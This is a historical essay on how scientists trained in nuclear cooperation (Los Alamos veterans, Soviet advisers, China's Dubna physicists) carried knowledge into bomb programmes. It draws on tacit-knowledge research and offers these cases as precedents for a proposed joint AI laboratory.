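# What scientists trained through nuclear cooperation carried into weapons programmes, and what this suggests for a joint AI laboratory

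## What nuclear cooperation transfers: materials, equipment, documents and skill

Nuclear cooperation is the sharing of nuclear materials, equipment, documents and training between states, mostly for electricity, medicine and research. It became an ordinary part of foreign policy in the 1950s. In December 1953 the United States announced Atoms for Peace, a policy of sharing civil nuclear technology and training in return for promises of peaceful use. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang 2010) describes the rival offer that the Soviet Union made to the Eastern bloc in January 1955. Some of the scientists who trained under such programmes later worked on atomic bombs at home. Their careers are a precedent for a proposed joint AI laboratory, in which researchers from several states would develop advanced AI together and eventually return home.

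On 22 December 1960 the physicist Wang Ganchang left the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and returned to Beijing, where he joined China's atomic bomb project. He had been JINR's vice-director, according to JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022). The accelerator he had used stayed at Dubna, but he took with him what he had learned there. He had also learned a good deal elsewhere, having taken his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner more than twenty years earlier.

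The product of nuclear cooperation that lasts longest may not be the one that matters most to a state that decides to build a bomb. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and a physicist has perhaps forty working years, but physicists can make more plutonium. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) argues for watching people because those with the right knowledge can produce their own materials even if governments cut off the supply completely.

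### The two tasks of a bomb programme

A bomb programme has to obtain fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) and design and build a weapon that uses it.

A weapons programme can get its nuclear material by enriching uranium or producing plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium's rarer isotope, uranium-235, and mainly requires precision engineers and chemists. For plutonium, reactor physicists run a reactor in which part of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium. Radiochemists, who specialise in radioactive substances, then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes need metallurgists to turn the product into usable metal. Building the weapon also requires metallurgists, along with physicists to calculate how the chain reaction will run, explosives specialists, and electronics engineers for the firing system and test instruments. Dennis,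 in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, adds that a programme needs money, computing power, a place to test, and institutions that can run a very large construction project.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that produced the first bombs, expected the material to be the hard part. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos because its job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. But the physicists were right that material would be scarce. By Dennis's account, the United States could not have had enough enriched uranium for a second uranium bomb before January 1946.

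### What a partner can hand over

Civil cooperation helps mainly with the first task, and a single agreement usually mixes several kinds of help. Soviet support for China between 1954 and 1957 included a research reactor, a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator), joint uranium prospecting and mining, and the training of scientists and technicians, according to the Wilson Center's *Soviet Policies Towards China's Nuclear Weapons Program*. It helps to sort such packages into materials, equipment, documents and skill, because a supplier's control over each differs greatly.

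| | Count | Inspect | Take back | Copy | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | By weight | Yes, unless the holder hides them | If the holder agrees to ship them | No; the holder must produce more | Use consumes some; dilution can spoil enriched uranium for weapons |
| Equipment | By item | Yes, on site | A portable machine, yes; a reactor, hardly | With good engineers and time | By bombing or sabotage |
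| Documents | Originals only | The contents, yes; the number of copies, no | No | At almost no cost | Only by finding every copy |
| Skill | Trainees, yes; what they learned, no | Poorly, through posts held and papers published | No | Slowly, by teaching and shared work | Death, emigration and disuse erode it |

In 1959 and 1960, Soviet leaders withheld a prototype bomb they had promised to China and recalled their advisers, as Wang describes. These steps could not undo all of the earlier cooperation, because the reactor and the cyclotron were already in China, as were many of the Chinese scientists who had trained in the Soviet Union.

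Governments that want to stop a programme mostly target materials and equipment. Dennis cites Israel's air raid on an Iraqi reactor and Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked the controllers of Iran's enrichment plant. People in training have drawn less attention, perhaps more because they are harder to see from outside than because they matter less. Carrigan complains that after the Cold War, American and Russian officials worried so much about weapons scientists leaving Russia that they did little to monitor who was coming in to learn.

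Documents can be useful for a long time. Carrigan writes that Iraqi centrifuge engineers drew on specifications in a report Gernot Zippe had written in 1960. But documents can also be of little help. China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis judges that the gift hardly sped up Pakistan's own bomb, because its scientists still had to learn how to build one. That would be striking, since the gift included both a design and enriched uranium, but it rests on newspaper accounts and on a guess about how fast Pakistan would have gone without the help.

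### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The Pakistanis supposedly lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work, or by working beside someone who can do it, and that writing does not fully capture. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy, such as a diagram, a data table or a computer program. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made much the same distinction in 1995, when they argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented if the skill died out.

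The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it is done. Medical students memorise lists of symptoms from textbooks but cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi accepts that teachers pass such skills on, but says the pupil has to bridge a gap that the instructions leave open, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was unable to say.

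Polanyi also had a political purpose. Dennis traces the concept of tacit knowledge to Polanyi's fear of state planning of science. If research depended on personal knowledge, the argument went, governments could not possess that knowledge and should leave scientists alone. Weapons programmes complicate this argument, because governments could still employ the people who had the knowledge.

Harry Collins, then a sociologist at the University of Bath, tested the idea by studying the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. He chose it because it either works or does not, so anyone could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build one. A Canadian defence laboratory had operated one in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the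 summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others, then checked his list against a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, a set of grant applications and the papers citing the original articles. He interviewed scientists at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

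Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve links he traced involved somebody moving for a longer period. He also heard of two cases where people had failed to learn from a go-between who knew all the details but had never built the laser. Collins later called this a "very clean result" in a conversation he published with Fetz. He gave a simple example of what written sources missed in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder with only a circuit diagram would set a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode.

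Some of this knowledge was explicit but kept secret, rather than tacit in Polanyi's sense. Scientists told Collins that authors held details back from their articles and that hosts answered a visitor's questions without volunteering anything more. In other cases the source laboratory did not understand why its own laser worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a laboratory that took this seriously found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

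Collins admits that he picked a new, experimental field because it would show the effect well. He also leaves open that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help, and a footnote suggests this is a real possibility. It reports that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more complicated version. So a competent group without a teacher may finish later but do the work just as well.

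Carrigan's example of tacit nuclear knowledge fits that reading better than she allows. Iranian engineers had everything they needed to make centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves until the engineers traced the fault to how technicians handled parts during assembly. They worked this out alone, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks, and could then have written the remedy on a card. But the delay may not always be short. Russian physicists measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, and Western physicists first managed to repeat the measurements in 1999, twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

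The cyclotron is a larger example of the same thing, from within nuclear physics. E. O. Lawrence developed it at Berkeley in the early 1930s, and his group published freely. But Dennis writes that only people who had built a cyclotron could build another somewhere else, and that Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the decade, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Lawrence's pupils and visitors took the machine to Cornell, Cambridge, Liverpool and many other places. According to Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School*, Japanese physicists reproduced every detail they had seen, including improvised repairs. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot tried to build one alone, got the magnet wrong and had to ask Berkeley for help. By 1939 almost every cyclotron laboratory had a direct tie to Lawrence's.

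Laboratories tend to put their founders at the centre of their own histories, and a tie to Berkeley does not prove that a laboratory needed one. Joliot's case is stronger evidence of need, because he had a Nobel prize in the subject and still got stuck. The skill also included maintenance. The early machines broke down constantly, and physicists elsewhere who began research with theirs straight away often met faults they could not readily repair, whereas Berkeley's staff spent long hours with their machine and kept it running.

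Knowledge can move from the last row of the table to the second through black-boxing, which means turning a craft skill into a machine or program that people can buy and use without that skill. Companies now sell particle accelerators to industry. According to Dennis, when biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands"; today laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. Some skill is hard to black-box because no single person holds it. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and that the craft knowledge laboratories pass on by exchanging staff may be of this kind. If so, a scientist who returns alone brings home less than a returning team does.

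### Weapon-specific knowledge and general nuclear competence

Lawrence's students learned to build cyclotrons by building them. Scientists who train in a civil programme acquire general nuclear competence, meaning skill in reactor physics, radiochemistry, metallurgy and instruments that serves both civil and weapons work. They do not build bombs there, so they do not gain weapon-specific knowledge (how to design and make nuclear weapons) through practice.

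General nuclear knowledge and weapon-specific knowledge both come in explicit and tacit forms. Explicit knowledge includes published tables of nuclear data, which are general, and bomb blueprints, which are weapon-specific. Tacit knowledge includes a radiochemist's feel for a separation that is going wrong, which is general, and a bomb designer's sense of whether a small change will matter, which is weapon-specific. The designer's skill is slow to develop. Dennis reports that American weapons laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer.

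General competence can be enough to start from. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had built an atomic bomb before. They had the resources of the United States and drew on what Dennis calls precursor fields, from metallurgy to experimental physics, as well as the soldering and fault-finding that many of them had learned as radio amateurs. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment with almost no resources. As Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, it asked three young physicists who knew nothing of weapons design to design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources. They produced a design, but they did not have to make fissile material or build the device, and building was the stage at which Collins's laser builders had failed.

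Civil and weapons skills overlap in places. Reprocessing chemists do the same work whether the plutonium is for reactor fuel or for a bomb, yet Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the Manhattan Project's real secrets. Explosives work is essential to a bomb, but a reactor school has no reason to teach it.

South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, sent scientists to American and European laboratories from the 1950s on, some of them under Atoms for Peace. Carrigan says their training was mostly restricted to peaceful technology. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan treats such training as the classic route to a bomb. But her evidence is a list of postings and careers, so it cannot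 show which skills from Argonne went into the weapon, or how much longer the same people would have needed if they had stayed at home.

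## People and papers from the Manhattan Project, 1942–1960

The South African careers do not settle how much a bomb programme gains from people who trained abroad. The Manhattan Project allows a closer comparison, because several groups took different things from it and then built bombs. The project was American, but British scientists and European refugees worked inside it, and French scientists worked in a laboratory that Britain and Canada ran alongside it. In that sense it was the first joint laboratory whose members went home to countries that then built nuclear weapons.

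The Soviet Union obtained documents from the Manhattan Project but no people. Britain's people returned with very few documents, and the scientists who returned to France understood plutonium but had never worked on a weapon. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, where staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Much of this comparison comes from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints his 1995 article with Graham Spinardi.

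| | People with weapon experience | Weapon documents | Work began | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | None | A spy's description and diagram | 1945 | August 1949 |
| Britain | About twenty from Los Alamos | A manual written from memory | January 1947 | October 1952 |
| France | None | None known | 1955 | February 1960 |
| Livermore | A small minority of the staff | Everything at Los Alamos | September 1952 | March 1953, a failure; first success March 1955 |

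### The Soviet Union: documents without people

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier in Santa Fe a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July and dropped on Nagasaki in August. Soviet intelligence passed Fuchs's material to Yuli Khariton, who was to lead the design of the Soviet bomb, and to a few trusted colleagues. The Soviet designers were already working on their own design, but they chose to copy the American one because the Americans had shown that it worked. No Soviet scientist had taken part in the Manhattan Project, and nobody from the project joined the Soviet designers.

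The Soviet physicists exploded their copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. By MacKenzie's account, this was four years after the documents arrived, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. When Khariton named the 70 people he wanted for the new weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, he had to explain why he needed so many, but the laboratory eventually needed many times that number. The physicists knew little about production. In 1948 General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, became Khariton's deputy and took charge of the engineering, and another senior engineer took over the electrical system. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, and that his people had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

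The Soviet scientists had other reasons to repeat the work, so the repetition is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it seems. Khariton told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, an interview for The Independent, that the sketches came without all the calculations and that his team redid the sums partly to make sure the material was not disinformation. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had the same fear, according to Shamberg (2001) in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study for the US Air Force Academy that draws on Russian publications of the 1990s. Shamberg adds that only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew that an American design existed. Everyone else received general instructions and worked out their own part of the bomb. Some of the repeated work therefore reflects Soviet secrecy and mistrust rather than the limits of what Fuchs could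 put on paper.

Estimates of how much time the spying saved vary. Khariton told Higgins that it saved two or three years, while the publications that Shamberg cites put the saving from the American design at one year. Khariton gave the higher figure even though he had every reason to play down the spies' role. He was angry at former intelligence officers who claimed the credit for Soviet weapons, and in *The Khariton version* he and Smirnov rejected the idea that spies, not physicists, had produced the first bomb. In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a number on the time saved, because the Soviet scientists redid everything.

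Documents also helped the Soviet managers choose among methods. In July 1943 Kurchatov wrote that he had analysed 237 intelligence reports from the United States, 29 of them on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine filters. The Smyth Report, the American government's official account, published in 1945, described the same method, and the Soviet Union adopted it. The plant was still hard to build. Nine institutions competed to develop the filters, and when the first sections started up in 1948 the machines kept breaking down. The project got no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

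Papers were also useful only if their readers believed them. A British committee's July 1941 report, which concluded that a bomb was possible, reached Moscow that October. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that nobody acted on it because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later and judged at once that very good physicists had written it.

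He could tell because he was a good physicist himself, so describing the Soviet case as documents without people is only partly right. The Soviet Union lacked people with weapon-specific knowledge, but it had plenty of general nuclear expertise, some of it acquired abroad. Khariton had taken his doctorate at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, and several other Soviet physicists had worked in the same laboratory. Between 1939 and 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

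The project also brought in about 200 Germans, who were useful for the kinds of work they had already done. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German project, became a key figure at the Soviet plant that made it for reactors, and he received the country's highest civilian honour after the 1949 test. Other German specialists spent a couple of days at the troubled enrichment plant but could suggest nothing, because they had never seen anything on that scale (Shamberg).

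### Britain: people without documents

British scientists had an early lead. Research at their universities went slowly until March 1940, which Fakley's *The British Mission* identifies as the turning point. That month two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum arguing that a bomb was feasible, and both later went to Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts nineteen British scientists there, while MacKenzie counts over twenty, spread widely across the laboratory's divisions. Peierls was responsible for research on implosion, the use of explosives to compress a bomb's core, and James Tuck proposed a way of shaping the explosives that became central to the plutonium bomb.

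The partnership ended in August 1946, when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. The bill had at first offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries, Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The final law made it a crime punishable by death to communicate "restricted data", a category that covered civilian as well as military information. On 8 January 1947, the British government decided to build its own bomb, according to the UK government's historians in *What's the context?* (2022). Like the Soviet scientists, the British planned to copy the Nagasaki bomb.

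Under their agreement with the Americans, the British had left their written records at Los Alamos. The returned scientists therefore helped to compile a working manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the bomb without repeating all the work behind it. Fuchs was the most useful contributor because he had been collecting information for Moscow, so he remembered the work at Los Alamos unusually well, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers out with him. Dennis points out that Britain and the Soviet Union therefore started from the same source. The Soviet Union had only Fuchs's documents, but Britain could ask him questions until his arrest in 1950.

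The veterans could list the bomb's components clearly and explain how it worked in principle, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. They knew a few tricks for handling plutonium, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was sketchy, and the Americans had not let British scientists into the factories that produced it. None of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were in files at Los Alamos. They felt sure of themselves with the explosives, but even there the castings shrank unevenly and nobody found a way to stop it. Engineers often had to invent the methods for building the firing circuits, and the women on the production line then had to practise them until they worked.

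Only some of these gaps concern tacit knowledge. The missing experimental results were explicit, and documents could have supplied them. The crucibles were a problem because no one on the British team had worked on them and gained the skill to bring home. The castings are a better example of know-how that even experienced people could not simply carry with them. Twenty people had seen only part of what an organisation of several thousand did. This fits Collins's view that some craft knowledge belongs to a community, and it suggests that the range of jobs the veterans had held at Los Alamos mattered as much as their number.

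The British did not end up with an exact copy either. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish the assembly in flight. In September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly changed the design at the centre of the bomb to make this safer, and the team changed it again in 1951. MacKenzie treats this as a failure to duplicate the American weapon, but it was also a response to a safety requirement that the Americans had not set themselves. The team had evidently brought a good deal of knowledge home, since it could redesign the centre of the bomb and still succeed at its first test.

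The programme outgrew its planners' expectations, much as Khariton's had. In November 1944 British officials expected a postwar research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The first test took place in October 1952. MacKenzie counts five years of work, but it was closer to six from the decision in January 1947. Either figure is longer than the Americans took to invent the bomb.

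The delay was partly due to missing knowledge, because the team had to redo experiments and solve production problems. But other parts of the British state also had different priorities and were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had far less to spend on producing fissile material. In the final year, the team was still solving serious problems at the last minute, including the supply of plutonium.

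### France: plutonium chemistry without weapon design

The French scientists who took part in the wartime work helped to produce fissile material but did not help design the bomb. Two of them later repeated in France work they had already done in North America. Lew Kowarski led the building of Canada's first reactor and then of France's first, which started up in 1948. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist, worked on separating plutonium in Chicago and Montreal. In 1949 his team in France extracted the country's first few milligrams of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

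They did this years before France decided to build a bomb. A weapons programme faced political opposition in France, and many people thought only a superpower could manage one. The British test of 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb in 1954. The next year it set up two research centres, one at Bruyères-le-Châtel for the physics, metallurgy and chemistry of nuclear materials and one at Vaujours for explosives. The project employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, and about three times as many in 1959. France successfully tested a plutonium bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. MacKenzie found no evidence that the French had tried to copy an earlier weapon.

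So the veterans helped France to obtain plutonium, and French engineers and physicists learned weapon design for themselves. This took them about five years, no longer than Britain took with its twenty people from Los Alamos. The two periods are not really comparable, because French chemists had been separating plutonium for some years before the weapons centres opened, whereas Britain was building its plutonium industry and its bomb at the same time. The similar timing therefore does not show that the British veterans contributed little.

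### Livermore: every document and two failed tests

Livermore opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data. Few of them had designed a nuclear weapon. Most of the founding staff came from a group of about forty people at Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Relations with Los Alamos were tense because its staff resented the way Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, had criticised them. Los Alamos provided documents and some technical help, but the two staffs did not always find it easy to work together in person.

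Livermore's first test, on 31 March 1953, failed so badly that the tower holding the bomb was left standing. Rivals from Los Alamos photographed the tower before Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a jeep. A second test on 11 April also fizzled. In April 1954 the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb released less than a tenth of the energy expected. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

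Dennis takes Livermore's first two failures as a sign of how hard it is to make a weapon from documents without the skill. He also mentions a rival explanation, that Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two bombs used an untried material for the core, apparently in the hope of making atomic bombs smaller. If that explanation is right, the failures don't show whether the documents were enough to reproduce the proven design.

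Other countries' first tests favour this rival explanation. The Soviet Union, Britain and France all had less of Los Alamos's written knowledge than Livermore did, yet their first tests all worked. MacKenzie concedes that these successes count, at least at first sight, against a strong version of the view that weapon skill is local. Livermore also had less to lose. It held its first test less than seven months after it opened, in a country with its own test site and a growing supply of fissile material, and the main consequence of failure was embarrassment. Khariton's team had one bomb's worth of plutonium and good reason to fear what Beria would do if the test failed. A laboratory with little to lose from a failed test will try riskier designs, so it will fail more often whatever its staff know.

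### Why Britain was slower than the Soviet Union

Britain took nearly two years longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, counting from the start of each full-scale effort. If experienced people were much more useful than documents, Britain should have been faster. All three countries knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known in 1942, but none matched the American time of about three years.

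But the Soviet Union spent on a scale that Britain never attempted. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. According to official Soviet figures for 1951, which Holloway gave to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, more than 600,000 people were involved. Over 300,000 searched for or mined uranium, mostly in Eastern Europe, more than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plutonium and enrichment plants. Beria also controlled the prison camps, which supplied labour for building sites and gave managers a strong reason to meet deadlines. In Britain, Penney's colleagues had to negotiate with other parts of the government for engineers.

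Even so, the Soviet project ran late. The government had originally planned to have experimental bombs by September 1947, almost two years before the test. Much of the trouble was in producing fissile material. In August 1945 the project's leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium. That year Khariton helped to locate about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is as much as the lower estimate of the time saved by the stolen American design. Later the project had to shut its first plutonium-producing reactor for a year.

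Shamberg writes that the Soviet designers had solved all their problems by January 1949. If a shortage of plutonium held up the test for most of the time before then, a few Los Alamos veterans at Arzamas-16 would have brought the test forward only slightly. The same may be true of Britain, where plutonium was still short in the final year. Wellerstein argues that making fissile material is most of the work in making a nuclear weapon. The date of a first test is therefore weak evidence of what weapon designers contributed, because a team that finishes its design early still has to wait for the plutonium.

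The British veterans may have saved labour even if they saved no time. Britain had a little over 1,000 people working on weapons in 1952, compared with a Soviet total of 100,000. But the Soviet total includes the plutonium and enrichment plants as well as the weapons laboratory, so the comparison can't show whether Britain needed less labour.

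## China's Soviet-trained physicists, 1955–1967

Soviet scientists copied their first bomb from a design that Klaus Fuchs had passed to them from Los Alamos. A few years later they were teaching physicists from China. They taught them for about five years, until the Soviet Union recalled its advisers in 1960 and left the Chinese to finish alone. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb in June 1967. But Soviet machinery, plant designs and data had also reached China by 1960, and most of them stayed there, so the dates alone don't show that trained people can complete a programme after the supplier withdraws.

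Some of the Chinese physicists had worked at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna. Several states funded it, helped run it and sent their own researchers there, much as states would with a joint AI laboratory.

### A secret laboratory becomes an international one

In 1946 the Soviet government approved a new type of particle accelerator. Scientists from the atomic project built it at a secret site about a hundred kilometres north of Moscow and finished it in 1949. By 1955 they were completing a second one there, which would be the most powerful in the world for several years. That August many Soviet nuclear physicists went abroad for the first time in years, to a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, they heard about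 plans for CERN, the West European particle physics laboratory, and proposed that their own government create something similar. The government agreed to declassify the accelerators and invite scientists from other socialist countries to use them.

Eleven states signed the institute's founding agreement on 26 March 1956: the Soviet Union, China, Mongolia, North Korea and the communist states of Eastern Europe. North Vietnam joined in September. The Soviet Union paid 47% of the budget, China paid 20%, and the smaller members each paid between 1% and 7%. The first director was Dmitry Blokhintsev, a Soviet physicist who had led construction of the world's first nuclear power station. His two deputies came from Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the other members had seats on an academic council. North Korean physicists also worked at Dubna. Under its rules, the institute was to share its research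 results with every member state.

Visitors could work on fundamental particle physics. JINR lists studies of pions and muons (two kinds of short-lived particle) and of the forces between protons and neutrons, along with radiochemistry and the design of detectors and accelerators. The agreement did not give visitors access to the rest of the Soviet atomic project, including bomb design at Arzamas-16 and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. So a physicist at Dubna could gain general nuclear competence, but no practice in designing weapons.

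Within those limits, the Chinese visitors spoke well of their hosts. Wang Ganchang recalled that Soviet colleagues explained whatever the visitors did not know and tried to get them equipment quickly. Zhou Guangzhao, a young theorist, praised the free debate and how quickly the laboratory took up new results from abroad. China's main party newspaper published his praise in April 1957, when the alliance was at its warmest and he could not have been at Dubna for long.

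China sent more than 130 scientists to Dubna from 1956 on (Chen 2025, *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*). They must have been one of the larger foreign groups, since the institute there had only 104 foreign specialists from all countries at the end of 1957. Nobody seems to have published how many of the Chinese scientists later worked on weapons.

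### Soviet aid to China, 1954–1960

JINR was a small part of what the Soviet Union offered China. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao Zedong asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China, then offered a small research reactor for training and physics. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, draw on Chinese and Russian archives to argue that he made the offer because he needed Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin.

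Mao intended from the start to use peaceful Soviet nuclear aid to build a bomb. On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a secret weapons programme, and on 27 April it signed an agreement with Moscow for a research reactor, a cyclotron, fuel, technical literature and training. Soviet officials almost certainly understood the purpose. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, recalled that while the reactor was being built the Chinese said repeatedly that they mainly wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb, but Moscow declined to respond.

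The training began that autumn. Qian Sanqiang, the head of China's nuclear research institute, led a group of 39 people who studied reactors, accelerators, radiochemistry and isotope production in the Soviet Union. Thirteen of them were Chinese students already there. In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Igor Kurchatov, came to Qian's institute in Beijing with about a dozen specialists. They wrote teaching plans, supervised experiments and trained Chinese staff to work with enriched uranium and plutonium.

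Shen and Xia write that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. They rely partly on an interview with a former head of the institute, and the larger figure can hardly refer to physicists alone. Chen counts 377 scientific and technical staff at the end of 1956 and 1,884 with higher education in the first half of 1960. The programme gained thousands of specialists in these years, but most had graduated from Chinese universities and learned the work in China. In 1956 alone the government planned to assign 2,462 university graduates to atomic energy. By comparison, Shen and Xia estimate that about 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering and design under the Soviet programme, whether in China or the Soviet Union.

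A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet advisers in the nuclear ministry, while Russian sources put the number at 640.

Soviet aid turned to weapons in 1957. In June Khrushchev defeated rivals who had tried to remove him, and Mao quickly backed him. On 15 October the Soviet Union signed an agreement with China to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell it equipment for enriching uranium, and help it prepare a test site. The papers the Soviet Union had handed over until then had never mentioned nuclear weapons.

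In 1958 an official of the Soviet atomic ministry told specialists leaving for China to explain how to make a bomb, but their orders allowed each of them to lecture only on the part of a 1951 bomb for which he had been responsible. One of the lecturers was Evgeny Negin, a senior designer at Arzamas-16. Soviet leaders refused a proposal to share a more advanced design. The specialists later believed that the Chinese had learned everything they wanted within these limits.

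Their Chinese colleagues called the Soviet advisers at the weapons institute "mute monks who would read but not speak." Their silence was partly policy and probably partly fear. According to a Soviet report of 1957, nobody had told several advisers what they were allowed to disclose. Afraid of punishment, they said nothing useful or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Even Vorobyev, whom the Chinese admired, had to avoid questions about nuclear submarines. A supplier can therefore send experienced people and still pass on little of what they know, because much of it comes out only in answer to questions.

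The alliance soon weakened. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. China then delayed handing over an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to examine, and when the missile arrived its heat-seeking sensor was missing. Khrushchev decided not to send the bomb model. For months his officials made excuses, including faults in the storeroom the Chinese had built for it, while the model and its papers sat under guard in sealed railway wagons.

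On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery to avoid endangering talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. It added that the delay would do no harm, because China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and had no use for the weapon data until then. The Chinese later named their first bomb "596" after the year and month of the letter.

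Soviet specialists kept working in China for another year, under tighter secrecy rules. Moscow recalled those at Qian's institute in June 1960, and by 23 August every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry had gone home. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

### From Dubna to the weapons institute

Wang Ganchang was 48 and already an accomplished experimenter when he arrived at Dubna in April 1956. He had been deputy director of Qian's institute since 1952 and had led a cosmic ray station in the mountains of Yunnan. He had also done some military work in 1952, during the Korean War, when the Chinese army suspected that American forces were firing small atomic shells. Wang describes how the physicist tested fragments with a Geiger counter and found no extra radioactivity.

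At Dubna, Wang led the group that built a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid propane in which passing particles leave trails of bubbles. The group took about 40,000 photographs of these trails and found in them a new particle, the antisigma-minus hyperon, the antimatter partner of a heavy, short-lived particle. *Under the sign of antisigma-minus-hyperon* (*Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, 2026) cites a colleague who dated the discovery to a Sunday in late January or early February 1960. Wang was by then vice-director of the institute.

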